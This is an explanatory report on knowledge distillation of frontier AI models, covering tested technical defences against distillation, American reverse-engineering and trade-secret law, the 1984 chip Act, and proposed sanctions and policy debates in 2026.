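Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The teacher gives the better one a probability of 90%, and the weaker stand-in gives it 30%. With $\gamma$ at 0.65, the service chooses it only about 55% of the time. The method hides some of the teacher's advantage over the stand-in because that advantage is the most useful thing for a student to learn, but it is also what customers are paying for.

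The team tested both defences on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using two kinds of student model. One kind trained on the answers as it received them, and the other adapted its training to the defence.

| Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adapting student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
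| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Both defences lower the adapting student's score by only five to seven points, although they look impressive against the ordinary student. They also lower the teacher's score by five or six points, so the teacher gets about 18% of the problems wrong instead of 13%. Honest customers therefore get roughly 40% more wrong answers and wait longer for them.

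On the harder MATH test, the teacher lost less than two points and the adapting student fell from about 15% to 13%, but generating the answers took 2.3 to 3.9 times as long. An AI judge rated the reasoning easier to follow under Product-of-Experts than under antidistillation sampling, and its scores agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30 traces.

Allouah and colleagues used small models and let the student adapt in only one simple way, so they regard their measurements of how much it learned as a lower bound. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that looked effective right after distillation had little effect once the student had trained further.

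A company probably can't make its model's answers fully useful to customers and also useless for training other models. It can make distillation slower and more expensive, and controlling who gets the answers looks more promising than degrading them.

### Why American law permits reverse engineering

If technical defences only slow copying down, a maker may turn to the law. For physical products, American law mostly favours the copier. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court let states protect trade secrets, but explained that this protection doesn't prevent a competitor from working backwards from a known product to find out how it was made.

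In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that forbade boat builders to use a competitor's finished hull to form a mould for their own. The Court reasoned that a state can't give a maker something close to a patent on an unpatented design that the maker has put on public sale. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means" of acquiring a secret.

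The law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer gave the standard economic explanation for these rules in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (2002). Taking a product apart and learning to make it is normally slow and expensive enough that the original maker can recover its investment first. The maker may also decide to license its knowledge, since competitors will eventually work it out. Buyers get lower prices, and competitors can build on what they learn.

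This reasoning depends on copying being slow or expensive. Samuelson and Scotchmer accept that legal limits are justified when a method of copying is so cheap and quick that nobody could profit from the original. Even then, they prefer narrow restrictions to a general ban.

### The chip law of 1984

In the early 1980s, American chip makers persuaded Congress that they faced this problem. A competitor could photograph a chip layer by layer and use the photographs to make its own masks, the patterned plates that transfer a circuit to silicon. Congress heard that developing a new chip could cost as much as $100 million, while copying its layout could cost as little as $50,000. Patents seldom helped because most layouts weren't inventive enough to qualify, and it was doubtful whether copyright covered the layout of a useful object.

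The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave chip layouts their own form of protection that lasted ten years. It still let competitors copy a layout to study it and use what they learned in their own chips, as long as the new layout was original. Competitors therefore had to do some engineering themselves, which took time and preserved part of the first maker's lead.

Few disputes under the Act reached a judgment. In the best known, *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*, AMD produced records of a long design effort, but a jury found that it had copied a memory cell from Brooktree's chip. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992.

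The cost figures for copying a chip resemble those for distillation, where the text alone may cost 0.1–2% as much as a frontier training run. But the $50,000 didn't cover a chip factory, and the fuller estimate for a distilled frontier model, 30–65% of the original cost, is much closer to the cost of the ordinary copying that American law allows.

How soon a copy appears could matter more to the maker than how little the copy costs. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and earns $100 million a month above its running costs. If an equally good copy would end all those profits, the maker needs a five-month lead to break even. The lags measured in 2026 are mostly three to eight months. But a near-equal copy rarely ends all profits, and frontier companies have kept increasing their spending on compute, so distillation has not yet destroyed the incentive to invest.

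A law for AI modelled on the chip Act might permit distillation by developers who add substantial work of their own. Kimi K3 would probably qualify, since Moonshot did its own pretraining, while a downloaded model with only light fine-tuning might not. The rule would be hard to apply because two models can behave alike with entirely different weights, so a court couldn't rely on comparing them directly as it can with chip layouts.

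### How existing law applies to distillation

Someone who buys a boat owns the hull and may measure it, whereas a Claude customer receives text, under conditions, from a model that Anthropic keeps. Lee therefore argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access and what limits applied to that access.

Copyright is probably the weakest claim. It protects human authorship, and American courts have refused to treat an AI system as an author, so Anthropic has no copyright to enforce in most of the text Claude writes. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or functions. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two cases in which courts allowed companies to reverse engineer software. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade had studied Sega's code to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix*, Connectix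 had studied the PlayStation's software to make a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The comparison works for copyright, but Accolade and Connectix had bought the products they studied, whereas Anthropic alleges that distillers used fraudulent accounts.

A patent could in principle cover the method used to train a model, but collecting the model's answers doesn't by itself use that method. Sokhansanj notes that the frontier companies haven't claimed patent infringement. A patent would also require them to publish how the method works, and they have chosen to keep most of their methods secret.

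It is less clear whether trade secret law can stop distillation. The weights and training methods are clearly secrets, but a distiller doesn't obtain them. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers can't be secret, because anyone with an account can get them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court let a company pursue a trade secret claim against a rival that had collected a massive number of insurance quotes from the company's public website. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling doesn't apply to distillation, because the case involved a private database and alleged copying of code.

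However, Sokhansanj accepts that the answer would change if distillers obtained full, non-public reasoning traces, and wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic's October announcement weakens that premise because, according to Zhou, the company was trying to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning. Encryption is a good sign that a company has tried to keep something secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. A company would still have to prove that the traces were valuable as secrets and that a particular competitor took them, but the claim is less far-fetched than it seemed in July.

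Contract law gives a simpler argument. Most frontier companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. American courts sometimes enforce such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering. But as Monash Lens points out, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a Chinese developer buys access from a reseller, Anthropic may have no contract with the developer. Anthropic would also have to show who was behind the accounts, put a value on the harm and collect the money from a company abroad.

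Breaking the rules for using a computer system isn't always a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't violated the Act when he searched a database in exchange for money. He had broken the rules on using the database, but he was entitled to see the records. A customer who trains a model on answers from a legitimate account is in a similar position.

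Someone who returns under a false identity after a ban may be committing an offence. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's details to get past a state website's login. An AI company that bans an account therefore interrupts the copying and may also make later access an offence.

Enforcement abroad remains difficult. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. CNAS reports that the defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

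### Sanctions and shared information

American officials who consider distillation a national security threat want the government to stop the copying that private lawsuits can't. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House promised in an April 2026 memorandum to tell American AI companies which foreign actors were distilling their models and how. It also promised to help develop defences and to explore ways to hold those actors accountable.

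A week earlier, two members of Congress had introduced a more detailed plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would have to publish a list of their names and update it every year for three years.

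Officials would then vote on adding each organisation to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The president could also freeze an organisation's property, but wouldn't have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could offer not to freeze the property if the copying stopped. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031.

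The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged its adoption. Zhou reported in October that no Chinese open-weight developer had yet been added to the Entity List over distillation.

CNAS supports the bill but warns that the Entity List grew out of controls on goods, like those of the Cold War, and that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as something it can control. CNAS therefore wants a second law to cover remote access and, in the meantime, an emergency order from the president. The order would first freeze the property of resellers and forbid American companies to serve the Chinese developers involved. If the developers continued, the government would freeze their property too.

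Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so a ban on those sales would change little. Sanctions would have to work mainly by frightening off resellers, banks and business partners. They could also hurt Americans. Just Security acknowledges that cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and that American firms whose products are built on Chinese open-weight models might face hard legal questions.

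Information sharing has much wider support. Each company sees only part of a campaign, but competitors worry that exchanging information could break antitrust law. CNAS wants the government to confirm that they may share technical warning signs, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. Companies could exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies with the same code would know they had received the same prompt, without either showing it to the other.

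A bill from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. The institute would first have to define a "distillation attack" and distinguish it from the sharing that open-model developers rely on (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, told Johnson that rivals can distil American models for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. That figure probably covers only part of the copier's costs.

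### Should distillation itself be illegal?

Sokhansanj would punish fraud but not distillation itself. He supports sharing information, tracing networks of false accounts and bringing computer fraud cases where the facts allow. He opposes treating a model's answers as its maker's property. He argues that if Congress defined distillation as theft to stop Chinese companies, American companies could use the same definition against each other. The leading developers, which trained their models on other people's writing, could then stop others from learning from those models.

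A broad ban on distillation would also prohibit much of what American AI companies normally do, which is a practical reason to protect its ordinary uses. Nathan Lambert, whom Sokhansanj cites, argues that distillation helps developers train smaller models, many of them open. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

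The main objection to a rule against fraudulent access is that fraud may not be the real harm. Distillation could pass on dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards even if the distiller used a real name. Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures if research showed a serious danger, but CNAS replies that policymakers can't wait for complete information. The rule's advantage is that a court can apply it without first deciding how much a student model learned.

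Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, would instead make distillation easier. He proposes a law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, which would protect AI companies from many copyright claims. The law would also stop those companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, at least for American customers.

Thompson argues that American open-weight developers fall behind because they obey the frontier companies' terms, while some Chinese developers allegedly ignore them. The Americans then learn from Chinese models that may themselves have learned from Claude. Thompson would rather they learned from Claude directly. Zhou reports that a defence bill in the Senate would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and also models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. That could rule out American models that learned from Chinese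 ones.

Thompson thinks the frontier companies would survive, because serving a model to millions of users is expensive and they do it efficiently. They also keep their customers through products built around the model, such as programming tools. If he is right, a few months' lead may be enough to pay for research. Otherwise, his proposed law would remove a protection just as research was becoming more expensive, and companies might respond by selling access to their best models only to selected customers.

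He also wrote in July that stopping distillation was nearly impossible. Anthropic's later results suggest that a maker can at least reduce it a great deal. His proposal would give American companies a right to distil, but makers would still have to tell American customers from foreign ones, because every foreign distiller would have a reason to pose as an American company.
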